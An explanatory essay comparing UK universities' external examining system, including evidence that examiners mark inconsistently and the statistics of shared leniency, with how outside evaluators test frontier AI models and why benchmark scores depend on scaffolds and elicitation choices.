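# What external examining in UK universities can teach the independent evaluation of frontier AI

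## How external examining works, and who checks frontier AI models

In external examining, a UK university pays academics from other universities to check how it assesses its students. An external examiner comments on exam papers before students sit them, reads a sample of the marked work, attends the meeting that settles the results, and writes an annual report. The aim is that the same degree result should stand for the same attainment at different universities and in different years. *External examining* (Bloxham and Price, 2015) lists Ireland, Denmark, India, Malaysia, Hong Kong and South Africa among the places that use the system or once did.

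The companies that develop the most capable AI models test their own models and decide when to release them. They have begun to let outsiders check some of that work, but the outsiders are few, the developer often chooses them, and there is no agreed standard for them to apply. British universities have faced much the same difficulties for almost two centuries. Researchers have studied closely how well external examiners cope with them since the 1990s, and their findings are useful to anyone designing outside checks on AI.

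### Why universities bring in outsiders

A British university awards its own degrees. Degree courses in physics or law have no national curriculum or common final exam, so the lecturers who teach a course usually also write its questions and mark the answers. Each degree-awarding institution is responsible for setting and maintaining its own academic standards, according to *External Examining*, a November 2022 guide from the Quality Assurance Agency for Higher Education (QAA), the UK body that publishes the sector's Quality Code. The Higher Education Academy's *A review of external examining arrangements across the UK* (2015) counted 159 such institutions.

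In this literature, "academic standard" means only the level of attainment that a mark or a degree represents. It is separate from the quality of the assessment process. A department can mark promptly, give full feedback and run orderly meetings, and still award its top grade for work that another department would put a class lower. The Higher Education Academy team treated this distinction as crucial to understanding their findings. Examiners are responsible for commenting on both the standard and the process.

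Universities share some reference points. A national qualifications framework describes the threshold standard, the minimum a student must reach to earn a degree. An annex to it describes the degree classes above that minimum, and for each subject QAA publishes a benchmark statement of what a graduate should know and be able to do. These are all written descriptions, so examiners still have to judge which one fits a given essay, and they do not always interpret the descriptions the same way.

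The system is usually dated to 1832, when the new University of Durham employed examiners from Oxford and Cambridge. Oxford and Cambridge also borrowed examiners from each other, according to the higher education site Wonkhe, and from the 1830s the University of London drew on both. The Victoria University's 1880 charter required internal and external examiners to conduct examinations together. Other new universities copied the model because they had no reputation of their own, and outside examiners helped them, as Bloxham and Price put it, to demonstrate the credibility of their standards. The arrangement rested on the assumption that a "gold standard" existed and that the ancient universities embodied it.

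That assumption became harder to hold as higher education expanded into a mass system. Courses grew more numerous and varied, and people outside the universities began to doubt that examiners could still vouch for comparable standards across all of them. Official inquiries followed. The Dearing report of 1997 recommended a pool of accredited examiners, consistent training, and an archive of old scripts to help keep standards steady over time. In 2009 a House of Commons select committee complained that the sector's evidence on standards was not always persuasive. The Finch Report of 2011 concluded that the system worked well on the whole and needed no major overhaul, but asked for more consistent practice and more openness towards students. QAA wrote most of the report's proposals into the Quality Code. Bloxham and Price argue that the inquiries repeatedly diagnosed the same problems and fixed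 the easier ones, which were matters of protocol, without asking whether examiners can apply a standard consistently.

The UK Standing Committee for Quality Assessment, a sector-led body whose members come from universities, regulators and student organisations, published the latest general statement of the role, *External Examining Principles*, in August 2022. QAA drafted it for the committee after 44 institutions responded to a survey and more than 170 people took part in roundtables. Five of the twelve principles address examiners, who should protect standards and comparability, review independently, help to keep assessment fair, stay current in their field and support inclusive teaching. The other seven address institutions, which should, among other things, appoint the right examiners, train them, avoid conflicts of interest and act on their reports.

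None of this is compulsory. The funders and regulators in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland endorse the Principles. The Office for Students (OfS), which regulates higher education in England, does not, and it sets no particular requirements for external examining. English universities still use external examiners, partly because doing so helps them show the OfS that their assessment is sound. The government has raised the prospect of a review, and QAA's chief executive, Vicki Stott, writes in *What external examiners do and why it matters* that she wants the sector to lead it.

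### One examiner's year

Suppose a history department wants to appoint a senior lecturer from another university as the new external examiner for its undergraduate degree. The department must follow its own university's rules, since each university writes its own. Two current handbooks, the University of Exeter's *External Examining of Taught Programmes Handbook* (2026) and the University of Leeds' *External Examiner Handbook 2025/26* (2026), describe broadly the same job but differ in some significant details.

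The department starts the process of appointing an external examiner. At Exeter, the programme director or a colleague close to the course nominates the examiner and checks that she meets the criteria. The Education Board then formally approves the nomination on behalf of the university's Senate. At Leeds, the head of school approves the nomination first, followed by the chair of a faculty committee.

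Leeds and Exeter normally want an external examiner of at least senior lecturer rank, and both exclude people with obvious ties. An examiner cannot come from the same institution as her predecessor, and the department she examines cannot supply an examiner to her own in return. Exeter also rules out anyone currently doing joint research with the staff who teach the course. Leeds finds first-time examiners a mentor, usually another external examiner.

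She will serve for four years. Either university can add a fifth in exceptional circumstances, and she must then normally wait five years before she can return. QAA gives four years as the typical term across the sector and explains it as a compromise between giving the examiner time to learn how the institution works and bringing in someone with a fresh perspective.

At the start of the year, Leeds sends each external examiner the previous examiner's reports and the school's replies, the programme and module specifications, the marking criteria, and a calendar. The draft assessments come next, since QAA does not want the role to be entirely retrospective. A badly designed question is easier to fix before students have answered it. Leeds sends the draft papers with model answers and assessment criteria. At Exeter, the examiner must approve the actual questions in an exam, where students work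 against the clock and cannot ask for help, but for coursework she need only review the planned format, length and intended learning outcomes. She does not routinely see first-year assessments there, because first-year marks do not count towards the final degree.

After the lecturers have marked the students' work, the department moderates the marking, which means that a second member of staff checks a sample to see whether the marking was consistent and fair. The external examiner then looks at a sample herself. Exeter asks for between 10 and 20 scripts or pieces of coursework from each assessment. They must span the whole range of marks and include work around each grade boundary, with some fails and some very high marks where there are any. The sample should include both work that was internally moderated and work that wasn't, and if several people marked the module, it should include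 work from a range of them. University staff may pick the sample, or she may choose it herself from everything available online. She also has a right to see all the work, although at Exeter only if the sample has given her significant concerns.

The external examiner judges whether the department's marks are about right as a body. She does not mark the work herself, which is the point outsiders most often miss. QAA warns examiners against pressing a board to raise or lower one student's mark, because that would be unfair to students whose work was not in the sample. At Leeds, if she thinks the marking is wrong, she can require the school to re-mark the whole group's work or one element of it, or to adjust the marks of everyone in the group. Edge Hill University's *External Examiner Fees and Expenses Policy* (2025) advises examiners that a gap of two marks either way does not normally deserve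 comment unless it falls at the boundary between two degree classes.

In early summer she attends the examination board, the committee that confirms marks and awards degrees. Her powers there depend on the university. At Leeds, external examiners are full members, the board is not valid without them, and they must explicitly approve every award and classification. Exeter expects the examiner to confirm the board's decisions aloud, for the minutes. If the members cannot resolve a disagreement, the chair must consult her and consider her views, but the chair's decision is final. In QAA's general description, which is closer to Exeter's approach, the board decides collectively and the external examiner does not usually have the final say.

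The examiner then writes her report, which Exeter usually wants within four weeks of the main board and Leeds within six. According to QAA, a report is likely to cover whether the university is maintaining the threshold standard, whether the assessment was rigorous and fair, and whether the students' achievements are comparable with those at other institutions the examiner knows. She makes that comparison only with places where she has taught or examined, which may be two or three, and not with the whole country. The report should also record whether she received enough evidence to carry out her role and whether the university dealt with the points she raised the year before.

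The university must respond to the examiner's report. At Exeter, a member of the department replies within four weeks, and a senior member of the faculty approves the reply. At Leeds, the head of school ensures that the relevant committees discuss the report and that the examiner gets a written response. A university need not accept the examiner's recommendations, but QAA expects it to record its reasons when it doesn't act on them. Students can read the reports, but the examiner can write in confidence to the vice-chancellor about concerns too serious or sensitive to share with them.

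The university being examined pays the external examiner, and it does not pay much. Leeds gives undergraduate examiners a basic £200 a year plus 70p per candidate for every 10 credits of the modules that count towards the degree. A full-time year is normally 120 credits, so an examiner responsible for all the modules taken by 50 second-year and 50 final-year students would earn £1,040. Leeds ordinarily caps an examiner's total at £1,700 a year, excluding mentoring. As of September 2025, Edge Hill pays about £632 for an expected 37.5 hours of work. That includes £108 for mentoring a newer examiner, which many examiners will not do. Without mentoring, the fee is £524 for 30 hours, or roughly £17.50 an hour before tax. Half of those 30 hours are for looking at students' work. Leeds and Exeter pay the fee only after receiving the examiner's report.

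### From a script to a degree class

A student's degree result comes out of three stages, and it helps to keep them apart.

First, a lecturer marks each piece of work, such as an exam script or an essay, usually out of 100. Next, the department combines the marks within each module into a single module mark, using weights published in advance (an exam might count for 60% and an essay for 40%). Sometimes an examination board scales the marks for a whole module, for instance when a paper was harder than intended. Last, the university applies its degree algorithm, the set of rules that turns all the module marks into one class of degree.

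Honours degrees come in four classes:

| Class | Usual name | Usual marks |
|---|---|---|
| First class | a first | 70 and above |
| Upper second class | a 2:1 | 60 to 69 |
| Lower second class | a 2:2 | 50 to 59 |
| Third class | a third | 40 to 49 |

Times Higher Education's *Myth belonging to another age* (1996) gave the same marks as today for a first and an upper second, and Exeter's examiners still check work around the boundaries at 40, 50, 60 and 70. British markers seldom go far above 80, so the scale is less generous than it may look to a reader used to American percentages.

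The algorithm that turns marks into a degree class can matter as much as the marking. A student might average 57 in the second year and 62 in the final year. A university that counts the two years equally gets 59.5, a lower second unless its rules round the figure up. A university that counts the final year double gets 60.3 from the same marks, which is an upper second. Each university chooses its own weights and its own rules on rounding, borderline cases and whether to ignore a student's weakest modules.

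The external examiner sees the first of the three stages most closely, because her sample consists of individual pieces of work. She sees module marks and degree classes at the examination board, mostly as figures that the algorithm has already produced.

### Who tests frontier AI models

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it trails the best in the field by a year or less. Most of the testing of such models happens inside the companies that develop them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading developers, describes a process in two stages. A company's own staff first test whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it could contribute to severe harm, for example by giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. If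 it has, the company adds safeguards, tests whether they work, and decides whether the risk that remains is acceptable. (The word "threshold" points in opposite directions in the two fields. A student hopes to get over one. A developer whose model gets over one has more work to do before release.)

Evaluators outside the company are broadly either private organisations or government institutes. METR, one of the best-known private evaluators, is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. It reviewed a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. The main government bodies are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have tested models before release and, as Brundage and colleagues report, found safety problems that the developers then fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have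 also assessed the safety of each other's models.

The Forum sorts what outside assessors do into three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In confirmation, an assessor checks the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, asking whether they measure what they are supposed to measure, or examining the argument from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe. A reviewer might ask, for instance, whether a set of biology questions tests the skills whose absence really holds back a would-be weapon maker, or only textbook knowledge. For robustness, assessors use their own methods, including adversarial testing, in which they try to get round a model's safeguards as a malicious user would. In supplementation, the developer hires outsiders because it lacks a specialist or enough staff. Confirmation is the closest of the three to what an external examiner does with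 a sample of scripts. Much of the best-known outside testing of AI is for robustness, which has no real equivalent in external examining because examiners don't set students an exam of their own.

Conditions vary widely between assessments. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators could only send prompts to a model and read its answers, as any member of the public can. A few, chiefly the government institutes, had seen more, such as a model's written reasoning or a company's internal documents. Contracts were confidential and drawn up case by case, participation was voluntary, and some evaluators relied on the developers for money as well as access. Most assessments covered a system at a single point in time, although companies frequently update their systems after release. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, including METR, so it is partly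 an account of their own working conditions. But the Forum, which represents the developers, agrees with two of its central points, that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments and that their results are difficult to compare without technical standards.

Most readers learn about the tests from a system card, in which a developer reports how it tested a model and what it found about the model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. The card often includes results from outside evaluators, but the developer writes it and decides how much to include. Brundage and colleagues found that some cards mention outside evaluators only in general terms, that details of method are often missing, and that developers sometimes use an evaluator without naming it. External examiners, by contrast, write their own reports, although the university designs the form.

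### Evaluation and audit

Brundage and colleagues distinguish between "evaluation" and "audit", which people often use interchangeably, and their usage is worth adopting. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used in training. They use "assessment" for either or both. An audit is a more demanding assessment, in which a qualified outsider works systematically through an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation is meeting a standard.

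If a developer announces that its new model will not help anyone break into computer networks, an evaluator tries the model on a set of hacking tasks and reports how often it complied and how often it succeeded. An auditor would also want to know whether the tested model was the one customers now use, whether the company ran the tests it says it ran, who saw the results, whether anyone softened them, and who had the authority to delay the release. An auditor can't learn any of this from the model's answers and needs internal records and interviews with staff, which is why Brundage and colleagues include "deep, secure access to non-public information" in their definition of a frontier AI audit.

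They write that, by that definition, frontier AI auditing does not yet exist. They propose four levels of assurance to work towards. At the lowest level, the auditor takes much of what the company provides on trust and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice, including METR's review of the Anthropic report, at the lowest level and consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

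External examining doesn't fit neatly on either side of this divide. The examiner looks at outputs, as an evaluator does, but somebody else has already judged them. She also checks procedures and attends the meeting where the university makes its decision. The table therefore uses "evaluator" for outside assessors generally, whether they test a model themselves or review the developer's tests. The last row is the loosest match, since a degree class grades one student on a scale, while a release decision determines whether a model is released to the public and with what safeguards.

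| In a university | In frontier AI |
|---|---|
| University | Developer |
| External examiner | Third-party evaluator |
| Exam paper and marking criteria | Test tasks and scoring rules |
| Script | Model output |
| Internal marking and moderation | The developer's own tests |
| Examination board | The developer's decision-makers |
| Examiner's annual report | Evaluator's findings, often summarised in the system card |
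| Degree class | Release decision |

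## Comparability: do examiners share a standard?

When an external examiner reports that a department's results are comparable with those elsewhere, she assumes that examiners at other universities share her standard. Researchers who have looked for that shared standard have mostly failed to find it, but the people who run external examining are sure that it works.

### What would have to match

Brown's paper for the Higher Education Policy Institute, *Comparability of degree standards?*, defines two courses leading to the same kind of award as comparable if they are equivalent in what they require of their students and in what those students achieve. For degrees to be comparable throughout the UK, all the modules within a degree would have to share one standard. This year's firsts would have to match those of earlier years, and a first in history would have to match a history first from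 any other university and a first in physics.

Brown thinks a single department could apply a consistent standard across its own modules, but considers it unlikely that many do, given the research on marking. Comparisons over time are weaker because examiners seldom go back to old scripts and instead rely on their memory of the standard. Comparisons between universities are difficult because people rarely read work in the same subject from several universities side by side. As for comparisons between subjects, the vice-chancellors' 1986 code of practice on external examining promised comparable degrees only in "similar subjects".

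In 2006 QAA warned against assuming that graduates with the same class of degree had met similar standards, whether they had studied the same subject at different universities or different subjects at the same university. Three years later the MP Graham Stringer asked Janet Beer, then vice-chancellor of Oxford Brookes, whether an upper second in history from her university was equivalent to one from Oxford. She replied that there was in general "very little equivalence between Brookes and Oxford".

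A more modest claim is that universities share a threshold standard, so they agree about which students should fail even if they might disagree about which deserve a first. Some of the quality officers interviewed for the Higher Education Academy's 2015 review thought examiners could compare passes more accurately than the line between an upper and a lower second. Brown would accept a guaranteed minimum. He argues that Oxford and Cambridge admit students with far better school results and spend more on them, so it would be surprising if their graduates achieved no more than anyone else's.

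That is a reasonable position, but it gives up much of what people use degree results for. An employer who asks for an upper second relies on a class boundary, so an assurance about the pass mark doesn't help them. The pass mark is also not obviously easier to judge. Bloxham and Price observe that the 2012 Quality Code emphasised threshold standards without explaining why they should be easier to determine than the differences between grades.

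### Six assumptions

Their 2015 article, which the previous section drew on for the system's history, is mainly an argument about what external examining takes for granted. Bloxham and Price identify six assumptions:

1. Academics agree on standards, and the agreement is stable over time and across courses and universities.
2. Everyone understands the external examiner's role in the same way.
3. There are processes that help examiners to reach a consensus on standards and apply it consistently.
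4. External examiners have extensive knowledge of the standards in their subject across the sector.
5. They apply those standards reliably, without the weaknesses of other markers.
6. They understand how complicated academic judgement and assessment are.

The other five matter little if examiners don't agree on a standard. Bloxham and Price cite studies going back to the 1980s in which people marking university work agreed poorly, and they attribute this to how lecturers learn to mark. Nobody can simply give a new lecturer the standard, so she picks it up from colleagues, moderation meetings and the scripts she happens to see, and ends up with a personal version that she takes for the common one. Most of it is unwritten, so she can't easily tell if it drifts. Bloxham and Price accept that academics agree in general terms about what they are looking for, and that markers who work together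 for years can converge on grades without much discussion. But agreeing that an essay needs a good argument doesn't settle how good an argument earns a 68, and convergence inside one department is little help to an examiner from another.

Examiners also disagree about what their job is. *External examiners' understanding and use of academic standards* (Bloxham and Price, 2014) describes four positions that emerged from interviews. Some examiners applied their own sense of the subject's standard. Some checked that the university's standards were in line with national ones. Others checked only that the university had followed its own procedures, some because they thought that was the job and some because they felt the university would not let them do more. An examiner who looks only at procedure adds nothing to comparability, even if the Lindop Report of 1985 was right to see no real danger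 in examiners acting as both advisers and judges, since academics combine the two every day.

The sector has tried to build a consensus mainly through written standards, including the qualifications framework, the subject benchmark statements and many sets of marking criteria. The American researchers Pamela Moss and Aaron Schutz studied a group drafting standards for teachers and found that its members settled on general wording that hid their disagreements about what it meant. The assessment researcher Royce Sadler argued in 1987 that describing a fuzzy standard at greater length does not make it sharp. External examiners also seem to make limited use of the national documents. They rely on experience and on the guidance for the particular assignment, which belongs to the university they are supposed to be checking. The best defence of written standards is that they give examiners something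 to argue over together, but this supports calibration more than it supports the documents themselves.

A few external examiners often cover a whole degree, so some of the work lies outside their expertise. Their knowledge of standards elsewhere is also limited, because most have seen only a handful of universities from the inside, usually ones similar to their own. Of the 584 examiners who told the Higher Education Academy how many appointments they had held, 464 had held five or fewer. More than half of the survey's respondents had been examining for at least six years, which is some evidence that they know the standard. But experience only improves an examiner's sense of a standard if something corrects her when she is wrong, and very little in the job does that.

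Research on marking in general finds that markers attend to different features of the same work, that the other scripts they have read affect their judgement, and that knowing the student can too. External examiners normally don't know the students, which removes one source of bias, but Bloxham and Price concede that hardly anyone had studied whether the other two affect them.

Few academics have any training in assessment. According to a 1989 survey published by the Economic and Social Research Council, examiners relied largely on experience and knowledge of their subject, and very little on research on measuring performance. It takes a historian to judge a history essay, but a historian who doesn't know how much markers vary has no reason to check her own marking.

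Bloxham and Price say that sound evidence for the six assumptions is lacking, but they do not claim to have disproved them. They find the principle of external examining hard to fault, because academics who regularly look at each other's standards are more likely to develop common ones. A defender of external examining can accept most of their evidence and still conclude that universities should strengthen the system.

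### Twenty-four examiners, twenty assignments

The best evidence on whether examiners are reliable comes from *External peer review of assessment*, by Bloxham, Hudson and colleagues. They recruited 24 experienced examiners from 20 UK universities, six each in chemistry, history, psychology and nursing. A week before being interviewed, the examiners each received five assignments in their own subject, all originally marked on the borderline between an upper and a lower second. All but the chemists also received the marking criteria. The examiners did not know the original marks, the year of study or the university.

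The interviews used a repertory grid, a technique derived from the work of the psychologist George Kelly and meant to bring out distinctions that people make but can't list. The researcher picked three of the five assignments and asked the examiner how two of them were alike and differed from the third. One examiner replied that two were well written in a good academic style while the third used colloquial language, so academic style was evidently one of her criteria. The researcher went through all ten possible trios if time allowed. Each examiner then scored every assignment from 1 to 5 on each criterion they had produced, ranked the criteria by importance, and gave each assignment an overall grade.

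The examiners produced 37 criteria between them, an average of 7.4 each, and examiners in the same subject had relatively few in common. In 17 cases, at least four of the six examiners in a subject used the same criterion. Each case covered five assignments, which gave 85 chances to compare how they applied it. All the examiners who used the criterion gave roughly the same score in nine of the 85, and exactly the same score in two. In 42, the scores ran from one end of the scale to the other, so one examiner might rate an essay's structure at the top of the scale and another at the bottom.

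The overall grades were no more consistent. Only one of the 20 assignments received the same rank from all six examiners in its subject. The other 19 each received at least three different ranks, and nine were ranked best or joint best by one examiner and worst or joint worst by another.

This is close to what chance would produce. If six people ranked five assignments at random, with no ties, each assignment would have a 52% chance of being ranked top by one person and bottom by another. That would happen to about ten assignments in 20, and about 19 of the 20 would be placed in three or more different positions.

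The comparison with a lottery is a little unfair to the examiners, because all the assignments had originally earned similar marks and may have had no right order. The grades are harder to explain away, because examiners' grades for a single assignment typically spanned two or three grade bands. But the researchers acknowledge that some examiners may have assumed the five pieces came from across the range and spread their marks to fit. Examiners were also reluctant to grade work without knowing its context. The 2014 report on the same interviews warns against drawing wider conclusions about consistency within a subject from so few people with so little information.

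So the study can't show how often examiners would disagree in their normal work. But its results make it hard to believe that experience alone gives them a common standard.

*Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking* (Bloxham, den Outer and colleagues, 2016) re-examined the historians' scores and found five sources of inconsistency. The historians used different criteria. When they shared a criterion, they sometimes understood it differently. Even when they understood it the same way, they could disagree about how well an essay had to meet it to count as good. Some criteria also combined several others. One historian's grid rewarded an essay that "explicitly and critically answers the question", but an essay can do one without the other. Finally, the historians weighted the criteria differently, ranking academic style anywhere from first to tenth in importance.

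A clearer list of criteria would help with the first of these problems and possibly the last. It would help much less when two historians interpret the same phrase differently, or agree on its meaning but expect different levels of performance. The 2016 paper concludes that some variation is inevitable and that universities should admit this to their students. Its evidence comes from the same 24 people as the two earlier reports, so the three publications do not independently confirm one another.

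### Why the examiners are confident anyway

For its 2015 review, the Higher Education Academy surveyed 602 external examiners and the senior officers responsible for quality at universities. It received 126 usable responses from the officers, who included staff from 98 of the 159 institutions with degree-awarding powers. Most respondents thought the external examining system was fit for purpose (88% of examiners and 97% of officers) and said it could be relied on to provide assurance that standards were right (87% and 94%). Among the examiners, 73% believed that those within a discipline shared a view of standards, a belief that the grid study calls into question. Despite these responses, the review agreed with the research and found "little evidence" that external examiners were effective in safeguarding academic standards.

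Many experienced people are confident of something for which there is very little evidence. This may partly reflect who answered the survey. The Academy reached examiners through mailing lists and a newsletter, and it accepted that people with a particular interest in the subject might have been more likely to reply. But this seems unlikely to explain a figure of 88%.

The wording of the question matters more, because "fit for purpose" leaves each respondent to decide what the purpose is, and they decided differently. In the same survey, 43% of examiners but only 13% of officers thought the role had been reduced largely to checking processes. The Academy concluded that the system appears fit for purpose if the purpose is to provide an outside view, a check on fair procedure and a critical friend for the department. An examiner whose suggestions have improved a course has good grounds for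 saying that the system works, but not for thinking that a first-class degree represents the same standard in Leeds as in Exeter.

Ordinary external examining also produces agreement, because the script arrives with a mark on it. The examiner asks herself whether, say, 64 is reasonable, and if she would have accepted anything between 58 and 70, she agrees. In the grid study, the examiners had no marks to look at. Bloxham and colleagues think this difference is a key reason why external reviewers endorse an extremely high proportion of marks in practice but diverge so widely over unmarked work. Each year of examining gives an examiner more experience of agreeing with other people, which she may reasonably, but mistakenly, take as evidence that they share a standard.

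She rarely sees evidence to the contrary, because nobody gives the same scripts to a second external examiner and shows her the difference. "How would we know?" asked one respondent to the Academy's survey, who wanted a chance to compare similar work from different institutions. Another called comparability "an illusion that needs to be maintained". Brown quotes a related point QAA made in 2007, that external examiners seldom criticise the rules by which universities classify degrees, and that this is not surprising when secure evidence for such criticism would be hard to find. A shortage of complaints from examiners is therefore weak evidence that standards match.

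### Random error and shared bias

Some disagreement between markers does no harm, because a degree class depends on many marks. Suppose a student's work is truly worth 68, the boundary for a first is 70, and markers' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 marks. These numbers are illustrative, but errors of that size are plausible. If six people marked the same script, their highest and lowest marks would be about 13 apart on average, and the examiners in the grid study seem to have differed by at least that much.

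A single mark will reach 70 about 34% of the time. Suppose the degree class depends on the average of ten modules, each with a different marker whose errors are independent of the others'. The standard deviation of the average is 5 divided by the square root of 10, or about 1.6, so the student gets an undeserved first only about 10% of the time. Most of the error cancels out because some markers are too generous and others too harsh.

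Averaging doesn't cancel marking errors if the markers all lean the same way. If everyone in the department is 2 marks too generous, a student who deserves 68 has an expected average of exactly 70 and a 50% chance of a first, however many modules there are. If everyone is 3 marks too generous, averaging over more modules makes an undeserved first more likely.

| Shared leniency | Chance that one mark reaches 70 | Chance that the average of ten modules reaches 70 |
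|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 10% |
| 2 marks | 50% | 50% |
| 3 marks | 58% | 74% |

A university can reduce random error on its own by using more markers and more assignments, but this won't reveal a bias its markers share, because that bias is in every mark. This is the strongest reason for bringing in an external examiner.

An external examiner would struggle to detect a leniency of 2 marks. Suppose she re-marks 20 scripts without seeing the original marks, and her marking has the same random error as the department's but no bias. The difference between her mark and the department's on any one script has a standard deviation of about 7. Averaged over 20 scripts, that falls to about 1.6, so a real gap of 2 marks would barely stand out from the noise. She would need about 50 scripts for the gap to be twice the size of the noise, but Exeter's samples contain between 10 and 20. Edge Hill also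 tells its examiners not to comment on gaps of 2 marks, except at a class boundary.

Those conditions are generous, since in practice the examiner sees the marks before she reads the scripts. If she learned to mark in a similar department, she may also be lenient in the same way, and then she won't detect the leniency however many scripts she reads.

### Two scores for one AI model

An AI model's score depends on how the evaluator runs the test. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean the prompts, tools and effort an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. Two competent evaluators can make different choices, report different scores for the same model on the same test, and both be right about what they measured.

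The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems taken from real projects. The model writes a fix and automatic tests check whether it works, so the score doesn't depend on a marker's views about structure or style. But the model runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and lets it use tools such as a file editor. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the scaffold alone changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives a range of roughly 55% to 72% across the two models and three scaffolds. Gaps of that size could easily change which of two competing models looks better.

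Scores from a developer and an outsider can differ by almost as much. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 scored 68% on the set-up used by Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, compared with the 76.3% OpenAI reported. The blog is a secondary source, but the gap is in line with Epoch's own findings about scaffolds. According to the blog, Epoch later improved its tools and removed tasks that gave different results from one run to the next, so Epoch's own scores from before and after that change are not comparable either.

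Developers change their methods too. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, traces how Anthropic ran the benchmark SWE-bench Verified from one release to the next. Its author had earlier written OpenAI's explanation of why the benchmark was no longer a useful measure. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic used 489 of the 500 tasks and gave the model three tools, including one for planning. For Claude 4, it ran all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 runs, and for Opus 4.7 it averaged five. The Opus 4.6 system card nevertheless puts successive models' scores in one table. According to the post, only the scores for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 in that table are comparable with each other.

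OpenAI used a subset of 477 tasks because of what Epoch AI describes as infrastructure challenges. Leaving out the other 23 tasks has a limited effect on scores. A model that solves 334 of the 477 scores 70%. On the full set of 500, it would score 66.8% if it failed all the missing tasks and 71.4% if it solved them all. That difference is much smaller than the effect of a scaffold, but it could still reverse the order of two closely matched models.

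Averaging 25 runs instead of five makes a score steadier without changing what it measures, much as extra modules do for a degree, but letting the model combine several attempts into one answer does change what the score measures. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers for its o1 model and of eight for o3, according to the LessWrong post. The most generous rule would count a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model with an even chance of solving each task would then score 50% with one attempt and 97% with five.

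Evaluators sometimes agree. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI finds that developers' own scores match those from independent runs. When Epoch tried different prompts and settings with one model, the average score moved between 74% and 80%, which is no more than chance would explain with so few questions. A multiple-choice test leaves an evaluator few decisions. Testing whether a model can break into a computer network is much more like testing whether it can fix software, because the evaluator has to choose tools and a poor set-up can hold the model back at many steps. Some tests also use a second AI model to grade the answers or play the part of a customer. This second model is the closest equivalent to a lenient marker, and Epoch warns that the choice of model can have a sizeable effect on the score.

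In a safety test, leniency means scoring a model's capabilities too low. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that developers' tests often underestimate their models. A company may leave out a crucial tool, or the model may give up early or put its answer in the wrong format, all of which a determined user could fix. Suppose a developer has decided to add safeguards if a model solves half of a set of hacking tasks. With good tools the model would solve 55%, but with the developer's scaffold it solves 45%. Running the test 25 times will make the estimate more precise, but it will still be about 45%. An outside evaluator who uses the same scaffold will get the same result, which will seem to confirm a score that is too low.

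AI evaluators have one large advantage over external examiners, who cannot fully write down their standards. An evaluator can publish the scaffold, the list of tasks, the settings and the number of attempts, and somebody else can run the test again. Evaluators can therefore trace much of their disagreement in a way that two historians cannot. The choice of set-up still depends on what the score is for. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models, and the leading commercial tools for finding out how much a model can do. The LessWrong post suggests that outside organisations run tests with both a standard set-up and the company's own, and publish both results.

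The score from the strongest available set-up should count for more when the question is whether a model is safe to release, since people who want to misuse it won't limit themselves to a standard scaffold. Exact comparability matters less here than for a ranking. If a model scores 20% under every serious set-up evaluators have tried, they can disagree about details and still agree that it is well below a threshold of 50%. If it scores 45%, those details matter, because a change of scaffold alone could raise the score above 50%.

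## Calibration: can assessors be brought to agree?

The 24 examiners in the repertory-grid study worked alone and gave widely different grades to the same assignments. The obvious remedy is calibration, in which assessors judge the same pieces of work separately, compare their results and discuss the differences until they agree on what each grade requires. If it works, they apply that shared standard to the other scripts they mark, at their own university or elsewhere.

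Royce Sadler, the Australian researcher whose view of fuzzy standards came up earlier, describes a calibrated academic as someone whose grades agree with those of similarly calibrated colleagues "without constant engagement in moderation". Universities often use the two words loosely, but they do different jobs. Suppose two lecturers disagree about whether an essay deserves 64 or 58. Moderation settles what this student gets. Calibration might use an old essay, whose author graduated years ago, to change how both lecturers mark in future. As O'Donovan, Sadler and Reimann (2024), in *Social moderation and calibration versus codification*, explain, calibration works on the assessor and moderation on a batch of marks. (The Sadler who co-wrote that article is Ian, not Royce.)

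Calibration also differs from training and written criteria. Training teaches external examiners their role, such as what to read, what to ask for and how to write the report, but a trained examiner can still mark a whole class too high. Written criteria list the qualities a marker should look for, such as analysis. Calibration is about standards, meaning how much of each quality a grade requires, such as how much analysis earns an upper second.

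O'Donovan and colleagues are uneasy about the word "calibration", because it suggests the accuracy of a scientific instrument. Examiners have no fixed reference for an upper second like the known weight a shopkeeper can use to check scales.

### Why more detailed wording doesn't help

Sadler thinks that universities can't fix their standards by writing them down in more detail, however well they do it.

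A marking grid might ask for "thorough" analysis for a first and "adequate" analysis for a lower second. If two markers disagree about where "adequate" ends, the department might define thorough analysis as covering most of the relevant issues in depth. The markers then have to agree on "most", "relevant" and "in depth", which are just as vague as "thorough". Another round of definitions would have the same result. The same grid can also seem to fit first-year essays and master's dissertations equally well, because markers interpret the words to suit the work they are marking.

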